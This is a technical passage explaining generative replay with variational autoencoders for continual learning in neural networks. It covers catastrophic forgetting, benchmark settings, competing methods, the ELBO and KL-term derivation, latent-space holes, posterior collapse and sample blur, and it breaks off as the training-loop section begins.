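# Generative replay with variational autoencoders: how generated data preserves earlier learning, and where it fails

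## Forgetting, rehearsal and the idea of replaying generated data

Generative replay is a method for training a neural network, called the main model, on several tasks in sequence without keeping the data from earlier tasks. The main model might be a classifier, for instance. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs on a set of examples closer to the right answers. A network trained on a new task usually loses its ability to do the old one. Generative replay counters this forgetting with a second network, the generator, which learns to imitate the old data. The imitations are added to the real examples in the new task's training data. The generator is often a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together, in which an encoder compresses each input into a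 short code and a decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Given a randomly drawn code, the decoder produces a new example.

### Why a network forgets

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on new ones. A network that learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and then, without those images, trains on 2s and 3s will soon label a 0 as a 2 or a 3. Each training step changes the weights to lower the error on 2s and 3s. That error contains no term for 0s and 1s, so nothing stops training from changing the weights they depended on. In *Three types of incremental learning* (2022), van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias trained a network on all ten digits, two at a time. Its final accuracy was 19.9 per cent, about what a network scores if it only ever answers with the last two digits it saw. The same network trained on all ten digits together got 98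 per cent.

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network 17 sums involving the number one, then 17 sums involving two. A single round of training on the twos was enough to spoil its answers on the ones. Even 2 + 1, which was in both sets, suffered at first. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. The forgetting is called "catastrophic" because it is much worse than forgetting in people.

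The same network, with the same number of weights, can learn all four digits if the 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s arrive mixed together, so its size does not explain the forgetting. Each step on a mixed batch depends on the error on all the digits. If a change helps the 2s at the expense of the 0s, the error on the 0s rises immediately and later steps reverse the change. Weights that work for both tasks therefore exist, but training on one task at a time does not push the network towards them. Replay tries to recover the benefit of mixed training by adding real or generated examples of past tasks to the training data for the current one. In its simplest form, the network minimises the loss (the measure of error) on the current data plus the loss on the replayed data, perhaps with a weighting between the two.

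*Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2019) lists cases in which the original training data can't all be kept or reused. A trained model's owner may have thrown the data away or lost the right to use it, a robot's onboard computer may lack the storage or processing power to go through it all again, and European data-protection law gives people a right to have their records erased. Generated data is a good solution to the storage problem but a less reliable one to the legal problem, because a generator that copied someone's medical record too closely would defeat the purpose of deleting it.

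### What the network must answer at test time

How much a network seems to forget depends a good deal on how it is tested. Van de Ven and Tolias (2018), in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, noticed that papers with seemingly contradictory results had often tested networks differently on the same data. They sorted these tests into three settings according to whether the network is told at test time which task an image comes from.

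Their main example is split MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and the split version divides it into five tasks of two digits each. A second benchmark, permuted MNIST, keeps all ten digits in every task but applies a different fixed random shuffle to the pixels in each one. Van de Ven and Tolias used ten such tasks and first padded the images to 32 by 32, so each shuffle rearranges 1,024 pixels.

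| Setting | Is the task known at test time? | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Given the pair, which of its two digits is this? | Given the shuffle, which digit is this? |
| Domain-incremental | No, and the answer does not require it | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair, whichever pair that is? | Which digit is this, whatever the shuffle? |
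| Class-incremental | No, and the network must work it out | Which of the ten digits is this? | Which digit is this, and which shuffle? |

When the digits of split MNIST are in their usual order, the domain-incremental problem is to decide whether a digit is even or odd. Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) write $X$ for the inputs, $C$ for the tasks and $Y$ for the labels within a task. In this notation, the network has to learn a function $X \times C \to Y$ in the task-incremental setting, $X \to Y$ in the domain-incremental setting, and $X \to C \times Y$ in the class-incremental setting.

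Task-incremental learning can avoid overwriting entirely by training a separate network for each task and picking the right one at test time. The aim is to do better than this by letting tasks share what they have in common. In class-incremental learning, a network that learns to distinguish 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, never sees training examples that teach it to distinguish 1 from 2, even if it preserves its old abilities perfectly. The 2022 comparison suggests this is probably why methods that only protect old behaviour collapse in this setting. Replay puts examples of 1 and 2 in the same batch, and most of the argument for using generated data relies on results of this kind.

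Both MNIST benchmarks are toy problems, and researchers now seldom use the permuted one because scrambled images don't occur in practice. Split CIFAR-100 is harder. It has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class, split into ten tasks of ten classes. In the class-incremental version of the 2022 comparison, even a network trained on all the classes at once reached only about 50 per cent, so that is the ceiling for scores there, compared with 98 per cent on split MNIST. The network's lower layers were also pretrained on CIFAR-10, a related dataset with different classes, and kept frozen throughout, which made the task easier for every method.

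All of these protocols also have sharp boundaries between tasks, whereas real data tends to change gradually. Many methods, including the usual form of generative replay, use these boundaries as the signal to save a copy of the old network, and it is less clear what they should do on a stream without them.

### Ways to protect earlier tasks

Methods for reducing forgetting differ mainly in what they keep from earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps the old weights and penalizes changes to them, with larger penalties for weights that mattered more to old tasks. It estimates this importance from the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a small change in a weight would affect the loss. Synaptic intelligence (SI) applies a similar penalty but tallies each weight's importance during training. Learning without forgetting (LwF) records the old network's outputs on the new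 task's inputs and trains the new network to keep giving those outputs. Stored replay keeps a buffer of real examples and mixes them into the new training data, while generative replay keeps a generator and mixes in its samples instead.

Comparisons among these methods deserve some caution. In the 2018 experiments, EWC scored 85.5 per cent on task-incremental split MNIST, barely above the 85.2 per cent of a network with no protection against forgetting. Van de Ven and Tolias later added a footnote saying that EWC would have matched SI with an extremely large penalty, and in the 2022 comparison it reached 99.1 per cent. Its class-incremental score was about 20 per cent both times.

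LwF uses the new task's images, such as 2s and 3s, to keep the network from forgetting 0s and 1s. This can work because the old network's output for a 2 is a probability for each class it has learned, say mostly "0" with a little "1", and those probabilities carry information about how the network responds to strokes and curves in general. Labels of this kind are called soft targets, and training on them is called distillation. The method depends on the new inputs resembling the old ones. On permuted MNIST they don't, and there LwF scored 72.6 per cent in the domain-incremental setting, below the 78.5 per cent of the unprotected network.

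### Random inputs, and why they fail on images

The idea of holding a network to its old answers on invented inputs goes back to Anthony Robins, who in 1995 proposed what he called pseudo-rehearsal. Before the new task begins, one draws inputs at random, runs them through the network and writes down its outputs. These input-output pairs then join the training data of the new task. Atkinson, McCane and colleagues (2018), in *Pseudo-Recursal*, with Robins among them, write the resulting loss in a form that simplifies to

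$$L\big(h(x), y\big) + \sum_i L\big(h(\tilde{x}_i),\, h_{\text{old}}(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

where $h$ is the network in training, $h_{\text{old}}$ the copy saved before the new task, $(x, y)$ a real example of the new task and $\tilde{x}_i$ the random inputs. The old data appears nowhere in it.

Rehearsal on random inputs works reasonably well for small problems. A network with ten on-off inputs can receive only 1,024 different patterns, and a few hundred random ones are enough to constrain its behaviour on nearly all of them. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Even if each were pure black or pure white, there would be about $10^{236}$ possible images, and handwritten digits make up a tiny fraction of them. A random draw looks like television static, and the network can keep the same outputs for static while losing the ability to recognise a 7.

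Atkinson and colleagues generated 2,048 random images for a network trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. The network classed almost all of them as birds or frogs, so the replayed data barely covered the other eight classes, and rehearsing with such images preserved little. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, tried random noise on permuted MNIST and found no benefit. In *Deep Generative Dual Memory Network for Continual Learning*, Kamra, Gupta and Liu (2017) report that a pseudo-rehearsal baseline averaged 0.574 on permuted MNIST, against 0.588 for a network with no protection against forgetting.

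Noise can be useful for rehearsal in some kinds of network. A dense associative memory stores patterns as resting states and settles into one of them from any starting point. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) reports that pseudo-rehearsal is extremely effective in such a network under settings where the stored states are prototypes of the training data, because a random start then settles on or near a prototype. The network therefore turns the noise into something like old data before it is replayed, which is already a form of generation.

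### Learned generators

Mocanu, Torres Vega and colleagues (2016), in *Online Contrastive Divergence with Generative Replay*, did something similar on purpose. Their model was a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older type of network with one layer of units for the data and one hidden layer. It produces samples by starting from random hidden values and recomputing each layer from the other several times. As new data came in, the machine trained on it together with its own samples, then discarded both. Across nine datasets, this beat training with stored examples in 64 per cent of cases and roughly equalled it in the rest. The test was limited, though, since it measured only how well the machine modelled the data, and there was no separate main model to protect.

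In 2017, several groups added a generator at nearly the same time. Shin and colleagues paired a classifier, which they called the solver, with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. The generator supplies only the inputs, and the previous copy of the classifier labels them, as in Robins's scheme. For this reason, van de Ven and colleagues, in their 2024 review, class generative replay with LwF as a way of preserving a network's input-output behaviour, despite its name. The generator is also a neural network and forgets like any other, so it has to rehearse on its own samples too.

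Shin and colleagues argue that only the generator's quality limits the method, and that with a perfect generator it would equal training on all the data together. This seems slightly too strong, because the old classifier's mistakes pass into the replayed labels however good the generated images are. The gap appears in their own equations, where the training loss uses predicted labels for replayed images and the test loss uses true ones.

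VAEs came into use for generative replay the same year. Ramapuram, Gregorova and Kalousis (2017), in *Lifelong Generative Modeling*, describe their work as the first to explore this. They wanted a single VAE that could generate everything it had ever been trained on, and did not consider classification. In their method, a "teacher" VAE generates samples of past data for a "student" VAE, which also trains on the new data and then becomes the next teacher. Kamra and colleagues did train a classifier, and they chose a VAE because their method passes new images through the generator and trains the classifier on the reconstructions. This requires a model that can encode a given image, and an ordinary GAN has no encoder.

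Nearly all of this early work appeals to the brain. Many neuroscientists think that the hippocampus takes in new experiences quickly and replays them, partly during sleep, to the slower-learning neocortex. Shin and colleagues add that stimulating certain memory traces together can create a false memory, which suggests to them that the hippocampus is more like a generator than a recording. Kamra and colleagues copied the brain most closely, with small short-term networks for new tasks and a "sleep" phase that transfers samples from them to a large long-term network. The full system scored higher than the long-term network alone on two of their four datasets (0.818 against 0.596 where each task was a single digit) and lower on the other two, including permuted MNIST. The analogy explains where the idea came from but gives little reason to expect the method to work.

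Any model that produces convincing samples can serve as the generator. Diffusion models, a later family, learn to remove noise from data in small steps, and they generate samples by starting from pure noise and repeating those steps. Ramapuram and colleagues preferred VAEs to GANs because VAEs train stably and a GAN may produce too narrow a range of samples. Replay compounds this narrowing, because whatever a generator leaves out of its samples will be missing from its successor's training data.

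## The variational objective and what its KL term does for sampling

To generate an image for replay, a VAE draws a latent code from a fixed distribution, the prior, and passes it through the decoder. The decoder was trained only on codes from the encoder, so the samples will resemble old data only if the prior and the encoder put codes in roughly the same places. An ordinary autoencoder, which learns only to compress and rebuild its inputs, does not ensure this. A VAE's loss includes a KL term that pushes the encoder's codes toward the prior.

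### Where the loss comes from

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, begin with an imaginary process behind the data. It draws a code $z$ from the prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, independently in each dimension). It then draws an image $x$ from a distribution $p(x \mid z)$ that depends on the code, and the decoder is the network that computes this distribution. Training should make the real images probable under the process, which means raising the logarithm of

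$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz .$$

The integral runs over every possible code, so it cannot be computed when a code has 100 numbers. Guessing codes at random hardly helps, because almost none of them would yield anything like the image. The encoder narrows the search by outputting, for a given image, a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the codes likely to have produced it. Ideally this would equal the true posterior $p(z \mid x)$, the exact probability of each code given the image. But by Bayes's rule the posterior is $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)/p(x)$, and $p(x)$ is the same integral.

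The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions $q$ and $p$ it is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Applying it to the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, and substituting Bayes's rule, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(z \mid x) - \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(z)\big] + \log p(x),$$

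where $\log p(x)$ stands outside the average because it does not depend on $z$. Two of the terms inside the average make up the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior, so the equation rearranges to

$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The last term still contains the true posterior, so it remains out of reach, but it is never negative. Dropping it leaves a quantity that is at most $\log p(x)$. This is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, "evidence" being another name for $p(x)$. Raising it either makes the data more probable or brings the encoder closer to the true posterior. With the signs reversed, it becomes a loss to minimise:

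$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction term}} + \;\beta\, \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{KL term}}$$

The original VAE has $\beta = 1$. Many later versions treat $\beta$ as an adjustable weight, but when it is below 1, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on $\log p(x)$.

### Computing the two terms

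The form of the reconstruction term depends on what the decoder outputs. If the decoder outputs a probability $\tilde{x}_p$ that each pixel is white, the term is the binary cross-entropy, $-\sum_p \left[x_p \ln \tilde{x}_p + (1 - x_p)\ln(1 - \tilde{x}_p)\right]$. If it outputs a mean for each pixel, with normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the term is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. The variance $\sigma^2$ sets how much deviation from the mean counts as noise.

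For the KL term, Kingma and Welling have the encoder output a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$ for each dimension of the code. Under this normal distribution, the average log-density of the encoder's own distribution is $-\frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}(1 + \ln s_j^2)$, and that of the prior is $-\frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}(\mu_j^2 + s_j^2)$. Subtracting the second from the first and adding up the dimensions gives an exact formula:

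$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \ln s_j^2\right)$$

If the encoder gives an image a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in one latent dimension, the KL term for that dimension is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386) = 0.82$ nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Moving the mean away from 0 accounts for 0.50 nats, and narrowing the distribution accounts for the other 0.32. Once a distribution is narrow, each further halving of its width adds nearly 0.69 nats, so the KL term would be infinite for an encoder that assigned every image one exact point.

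The reconstruction term has no such formula, because it averages over everything the decoder might do with codes from $q$. One can estimate it by drawing a code, but the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights, cannot pass through a random draw in any simple way. The standard workaround of the time gave gradients too noisy to use. Kingma and Welling draw the randomness separately and write

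$$z = \mu + s\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

This reparameterisation trick leaves the code's distribution unchanged but makes the code an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $s$, so gradients can flow through it to the encoder. In each training step, the encoder turns a batch of images into means and standard deviations, which are combined with noise to give codes. The decoder turns the codes into images, and a single update changes both networks. One noise draw per image was enough in their experiments, with batches of 100.

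The VAE loss in van de Ven and Tolias's appendix has its signs reversed. Their replay generator has 100 latent dimensions and a standard normal prior, and the appendix gives the KL part of the loss as $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j (1 + \ln s_j^2 - \mu_j^2 - s_j^2)$ and the reconstruction part as $\sum_p \left[x_p \ln \tilde{x}_p + (1 - x_p)\ln(1 - \tilde{x}_p)\right]$. Both are the negatives of the terms above, so their sum is the ELBO, which training should maximise. The example dimension would contribute −0.82. Minimising this sum would drive the encoder's means towards infinity and every decoded pixel towards the opposite of the original. Their generator produced usable digits, so the experiments cannot have run that way. Nalagatla and Grandhe (2025) make the same mistake in *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning*, where they describe a generator trained to "minimize" the ELBO.

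### Codes from the prior must land where the decoder trained

Suppose a generator with a one-dimensional code has learned two tasks. The encoder places the images of task 1 around −2 and those of task 2 around +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The decoder has trained on codes near these two centres and turns them into good images. Replay, however, draws its codes from the standard normal prior. About 68.3 per cent of the draws fall between −1 and 1, and another 0.3 per cent fall below −3 or above 3. In total, about 69 per cent lie more than two standard deviations from both centres, where the decoder has had almost no training. Its output there depends on how the network interpolates, and may be a blurred mix of a digit from each task.

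*Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) used batches of 128 replayed images. In a batch of that size, about 88 would be of this kind. The old main model would label them anyway, because nothing checks that an input belongs to any class. More dimensions can make the problem worse. If three independent dimensions each had a gap like this one, only about 3 per cent of draws would be near familiar codes in all three.

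Without a KL term, training could just as well place the clusters at −50 and +50, and almost every draw from the prior would miss them. The KL term penalizes such distances. At −2 and +2, the penalty is 2.32 nats per image, so training will settle there only if the separation reduces reconstruction error by more than that.

What matters for sampling is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, which comes from averaging the encoder's output over all the images. This is the aggregate posterior, $q(z)$. Hoffman and Johnson showed in 2016 that the KL term, averaged over the data, splits into two parts:

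$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big] = I(x; z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first part, $I(x; z)$, is the mutual information, which measures how much information the code contains about the image. The other part is the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. In the two-task example, if all the images of a task share one distribution over codes, the code contains information only about which task an image came from. That information amounts to $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so the remaining 1.63 nats are mismatch.

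Another encoder could keep the same standard deviation of 0.5 but spread its means in a bell curve around 0 with variance 0.75. The two variances add up to 1, so the aggregate posterior is exactly the prior, and every draw from the prior lands where the decoder has trained. This code also carries 0.69 nats of information, and its average KL term is 0.69 nats. If the reconstructions are equally good, the loss is lower for this encoder than for the previous one, so training favors the arrangement that works better for replay.

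The loss contains only the sum of the two parts. As Demisse (2026) points out in *λ-VAE*, minimising the KL term therefore lowers the information and the mismatch together, although a generator needs only the mismatch to shrink. Mutual information is never negative, so the mismatch can't exceed the average KL term, and a small KL term guarantees a good match. *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) therefore goes a little too far when it calls the image-by-image penalty fundamentally insufficient because it places no explicit constraint on the aggregate posterior. But the guarantee is weak in practice, since VAEs that reconstruct images well often have KL terms above 100 nats, which leaves plenty of room for mismatch.

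### How large the mismatch is in practice

Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, measured the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior in VAEs with 160 latent dimensions on coloured MNIST digits, CelebA face photographs and CIFAR-10. The two distributions differed on all three datasets, and the gap grew with the complexity of the data. Using a far more flexible family of encoder distributions did not close the gap.

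They then searched the prior for codes that had low probability under the aggregate posterior and decoded them. The digits came out with thickened lines, and the photographs with strong white backgrounds. These codes were scattered throughout the prior, so they can't be avoided by excluding one region. The ELBO doesn't reliably identify the bad samples either. It was lower for them than for real images on coloured MNIST, as it should be, but higher on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

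Better reconstruction did not mean better samples either when Rosca and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of decoder output. The more expressive output gave better reconstructions because the codes carried more information about each image, but the mismatch rose from 44.7 to 256.7 nats. This matters when choosing a replay generator, because it is natural to inspect reconstructions during training, yet they are a poor guide to the samples the model will generate from the prior.

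The literature calls these poorly covered regions "holes". *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) defines them as regions with high density under the prior and very low density under the aggregate posterior, and proposes learning to reject draws that fall into them. One could also change the prior. *Variational Autoencoder with Implicit Optimal Priors* (2018) shows that the aggregate posterior is the prior that maximises the VAE's objective, but the KL term then has no exact formula. *Balancing Reconstruction Quality and Regularisation in ELBO for VAEs* (2019) adds that sampling from the aggregate posterior means storing the encoder's output for every training image, and that the samples would resemble only those images. For replay, this would amount to keeping a compressed buffer of old data. The paper instead fits a mixture of a few normal distributions, and mixture priors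 have since become a common remedy. *VAMP-Diff* (2026), which models optical recordings of the pulse, uses one for this reason.

*CoVAE* (2025) attributes the poor quality of VAE samples mostly to holes. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (Dutta, Amballa and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check of this claim. Its method trains an ordinary VAE and only then fits a flexible prior to the aggregate posterior, so the improvement in samples comes from drawing better codes. The paper measures sample quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated and real images using the features of a pretrained network. Lower distances are better.

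| Dataset | Standard normal prior | Fitted prior | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.3 | 8.1 | 58% |
| CelebA (64 × 64) | 48.7 | 35.9 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108.6 | 76.4 | 30% |

So holes may well be the main problem on digits. On photographs, most of the distance remains after the prior improves, which suggests that the decoder's output is the bigger problem there. The fitted prior can also be simple. In the same comparison, a plain autoencoder with a mild penalty on its codes and a mixture of normal distributions as its fitted prior reached 8.7 on MNIST and 74.2 on CIFAR-10. With a single normal distribution instead, it scored 22.2 on MNIST.

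### When the KL term erases information

The KL term reaches its minimum of zero when the encoder ignores the image and outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every input. The aggregate posterior then equals the prior exactly, but the code contains no information about the image. This is called posterior collapse, and it can affect all the latent dimensions or only some. If they all collapse and the decoder is simple, the best it can do is output the average of the whole training set for every code. A replay generator in this state would produce the same grey blur for every past class.

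A small model shows exactly when information disappears. In a linear VAE, the encoder and decoder only multiply and add. Consider one direction in the data, say a pattern of pixels that brighten and darken together, along which the images vary with variance $\lambda$. The decoder multiplies the code by a weight $w$. The encoder's mean is $v$ times the image's value along the direction, and its standard deviation is $s$. The decoder noise is $\sigma^2$ and the weight on the KL term is $\beta$. For a given $w$, setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives

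$$v = \frac{w}{w^2 + \beta\sigma^2}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{w^2 + \beta\sigma^2}.$$

Putting these back into the loss leaves, apart from constants, $\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\lambda/M + \ln M\right)$ with $M = w^2 + \beta\sigma^2$. This is smallest at $M = \lambda$. Since $M$ cannot be less than $\beta\sigma^2$, the result is

$$w^2 = \begin{cases} \lambda - \beta\sigma^2 & \text{if } \lambda > \beta\sigma^2 \\ 0 & \text{if } \lambda \le \beta\sigma^2 . \end{cases}$$

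The decoder's output has variance $w^2$ along this direction, which equals $\lambda - \beta\sigma^2$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, a direction with an original variance of 4 keeps 3, and one with 0.8 keeps none. The first direction keeps 2 at $\beta = 2$ and none at $\beta = 4$. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, prove the case $\beta = 1$ for any number of directions and observe that changing $\beta$ is equivalent to rescaling $\sigma^2$.

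At $\beta = 1$, adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the output would restore the lost variance, but as independent grain in every pixel. People usually skip this step and take the decoder's mean output as the sample, so a new generator trained on these samples starts from the reduced variance. When the data follow a normal distribution, the linear model's samples are too uniform even though its codes match the prior perfectly and leave no holes, since $v^2\lambda + s^2 = 1$ for every $\beta$.

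The formula ranks directions by variance, not by meaning, so a faint stroke that separates two classes is lost before a strong variation in thickness that separates none. Pooling tasks makes this worse. Suppose a feature has variance 5 in one task and is constant, at the same average value, in nine others. A linear VAE with $\beta\sigma^2 = 1$ would keep 4 of the 5 units of variance if it trained on that task alone. Over all ten tasks in equal shares, the variance is only 0.5, which is below $\beta\sigma^2$, so the model drops the feature.

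*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a threshold of this kind holds for nonlinear networks. It derives a condition for total collapse, which is that $\beta\sigma^2$ exceeds the largest variance along any direction of the data. For CIFAR-10 images reduced to 8 by 8 grey pixels, this variance was 23.78, and the trained network's KL term reached zero at about that value as $\sigma^2$ increased. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, a convolutional network with $\sigma^2$ fixed at 1 collapsed when $\beta$ was near the predicted 22.15. These tests fit the condition well, but the proof examines only whether the collapsed state is stable against small changes, so it does not exclude a better solution further away.

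In practice, $\beta$ is usually far below the threshold for total collapse, and the main risk is losing the weaker directions one by one. An implementation can still make $\beta$ very high by accident, because averaging the reconstruction term over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image while leaving the KL term as a sum has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 784.

Lucas and colleagues measured partial collapse in ordinary nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST. They counted a dimension as collapsed if the encoder's distribution stayed within 0.01 nats of the prior for at least 99 per cent of the images. The last column gives the ELBO after they re-fitted $\sigma^2$ to the trained network, and values closer to zero are better.

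| Decoder noise $\sigma^2$ in training | Collapsed dimensions | KL term (nats) | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9% | 28.8 | −1098 |
| 1 | 27.4% | 125.4 | −1018 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 368.7 | −1191 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 695.9 | −2091 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 756.2 | −1745 |

The best model had more than a quarter of its dimensions collapsed, so some collapse is harmless and probably useful. The corners of an MNIST image are always black, for instance, so the latent code doesn't need to represent them. Rosca and colleagues likewise found that VAEs with 1,000 or even 10,000 latent dimensions left the surplus unused. The models in the bottom rows of the table have no collapsed dimensions, and their KL term is about 700 nats, which allows a large mismatch with the prior.

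### Whether the KL term is to blame

Most explanations attribute collapse to the KL term, and many remedies weaken that term. One raises $\beta$ gradually from 0 to 1 during training. Another, "free bits", ignores the KL term in any dimension where it is already below a set level. Lucas and colleagues disagree with this explanation. They prove that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no bad local optima beyond those of $\log p(x)$, which contains no KL term. They attribute collapse instead to fixing $\sigma^2$ too high, so that the model explains real variation as noise. Many public implementations fix it at 1. Learning $\sigma^2$ along with the weights makes the linear model's collapsed solutions unstable.

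In the Gaussian case the dispute is partly about how the objective is parameterised, because only the product $\beta\sigma^2$ determines which latent dimensions avoid collapse. The choice still matters in practice, since training can learn $\sigma^2$ but $\beta$ has to be set by hand. Learning $\sigma^2$ did not fully prevent collapse in the nonlinear experiments. Networks that started from $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ ended at similar values, 1.32 and 1.19, but 74 per cent of the dimensions had collapsed in the first and 23 per cent in the second. Gradually raising $\beta$ did not give a lasting fix either, because the dimensions typically collapsed again once normal training resumed.

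Demisse puts more weight on how training unfolds. The KL term pulls each standard deviation $s$ towards 1 with a force of $1/s - s$, which weakens as $s$ approaches 1. The opposing pull from the reconstruction term weakens too, and if it weakens faster, the dimension collapses permanently. This happens most easily with powerful decoders that predict each pixel from the previous ones, because they can predict well without the code. In theory, the critical ratio of the two forces is 1, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment a ratio of about 0.006 separated active dimensions from collapsed ones, so the theoretical threshold is of little use for predicting collapse.

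The second cause of collapse, according to Demisse, is the sampling noise, which hides part of what the encoder has computed. If the signal reaching the decoder is already weak, the decoder loses little when it stops. Demisse proposes drawing codes with noise $s^{\lambda}$ while still using $s$ in the KL term. Here $\lambda$ is an exponent of at least 1, not the data variance above. On a black-and-white version of MNIST, this change reduced the number of collapsed dimensions from 16 to 1.

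This fix has a drawback that matters for replay. With $s = 0.5$, a mean of 1 and an exponent of 2, the decoder receives codes with a standard deviation of 0.25. The KL term is still 0.82 nats, although the true divergence from the prior is 1.42. The encoder can therefore pack its codes into tighter clusters than the loss accounts for, which leaves wider gaps between them. Demisse acknowledges the risk to random generation and provides a setting that trades it against reconstruction. The main reported gains are in reconstruction and in the information the code carries.

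Other remedies run into the same problem. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) plotted the aggregate posteriors of several methods for preventing posterior collapse, all trained on Yahoo texts. The more strongly a method prevented collapse, whether by free bits, a smaller $\beta$ or a constraint on the encoder's output, the more its aggregate posterior departed from the prior. The paper's own method penalises this mismatch over groups of examples, and it avoided both collapse and mismatch as the groups grew larger. The result is encouraging, though the evidence is from text.

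Collapse also harms some generators less than others. A decoder that draws pixels one after another has its own source of randomness, so it may produce varied, sharp images while ignoring the code. Demisse compared two such models with almost identical likelihood scores (3.518 and 3.494 bits per colour value), although one devoted 6.2 times as much of its decoder's capacity to the code as the other. Either might serve for replay if only the samples mattered, but a collapsed code can no longer be used to choose what to generate.

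### Why the samples blur

Even when a code lands in well-covered territory, the decoder's output tends to be blurred. The encoder's distributions for similar images overlap, so the same code may stand for several different images, and the decoder has to give one answer for all of them. With squared error, the best answer is an average. Li and colleagues derive it for the Gaussian decoder, and for a finite training set of images $x_i$ it is

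$$f(z) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, q(z \mid x_i)}{\sum_i q(z \mid x_i)} .$$

Each training image contributes to the average in proportion to how likely the encoder is to assign it the code $z$. Binary cross-entropy leads to the same average.

If two equally likely images share a code but differ in the position of an edge, a given pixel may be black (0) in one and white (1) in the other. Guessing either black or white for that pixel gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while guessing mid-grey gives 0.25. The expected loss is therefore lower for a grey band along the edge than for a sharp edge in either place, although neither image contains any grey. A pixel-by-pixel loss also penalises a sharp edge that is one pixel out of position, which a person would accept as a good copy. Rosca and colleagues describe pixel-by-pixel likelihoods as a well-known cause of blur in both samples and reconstructions.

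The KL term adds to the averaging because it widens the encoder's distributions, which increases their overlap. In the linear model, reconstruction shrinks an image towards the mean, multiplying its deviation along a direction of variance $\lambda$ by $1 - \beta\sigma^2/\lambda$. With $\beta\sigma^2 = 1$, a direction of variance 4 retains 75 per cent of its amplitude, and one of variance 1.25 retains 20 per cent. Most of the variance in photographs lies in broad areas of light and colour, and little in texture and fine outlines, so reconstructions lose fine detail first.

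Lowering $\beta$ or $\sigma^2$ sharpens the reconstructions, but the codes carry more information and tend to stray further from the prior. Rosca and colleagues also examined hybrids that replace parts of the VAE's loss with a GAN's discriminator, which avoids pixel-by-pixel comparison. They concluded that the hybrids were harder to scale and evaluate than VAEs and generated no better images than GANs. How much blur matters for replay depends on what the main model has to recognise. A blurred 7 is still recognisable, but in a 32-by-32 photograph from CIFAR-100, blur may remove the texture that distinguishes one animal from another.

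## The training loop, from first task to last

Once a VAE can produce recognisable images from old tasks, generative replay trains in rounds, one per task. Each round retrains both the generator and the main model on a mixture of real and generated data. Shin and colleagues described this procedure in 2017, and most later versions keep its structure.
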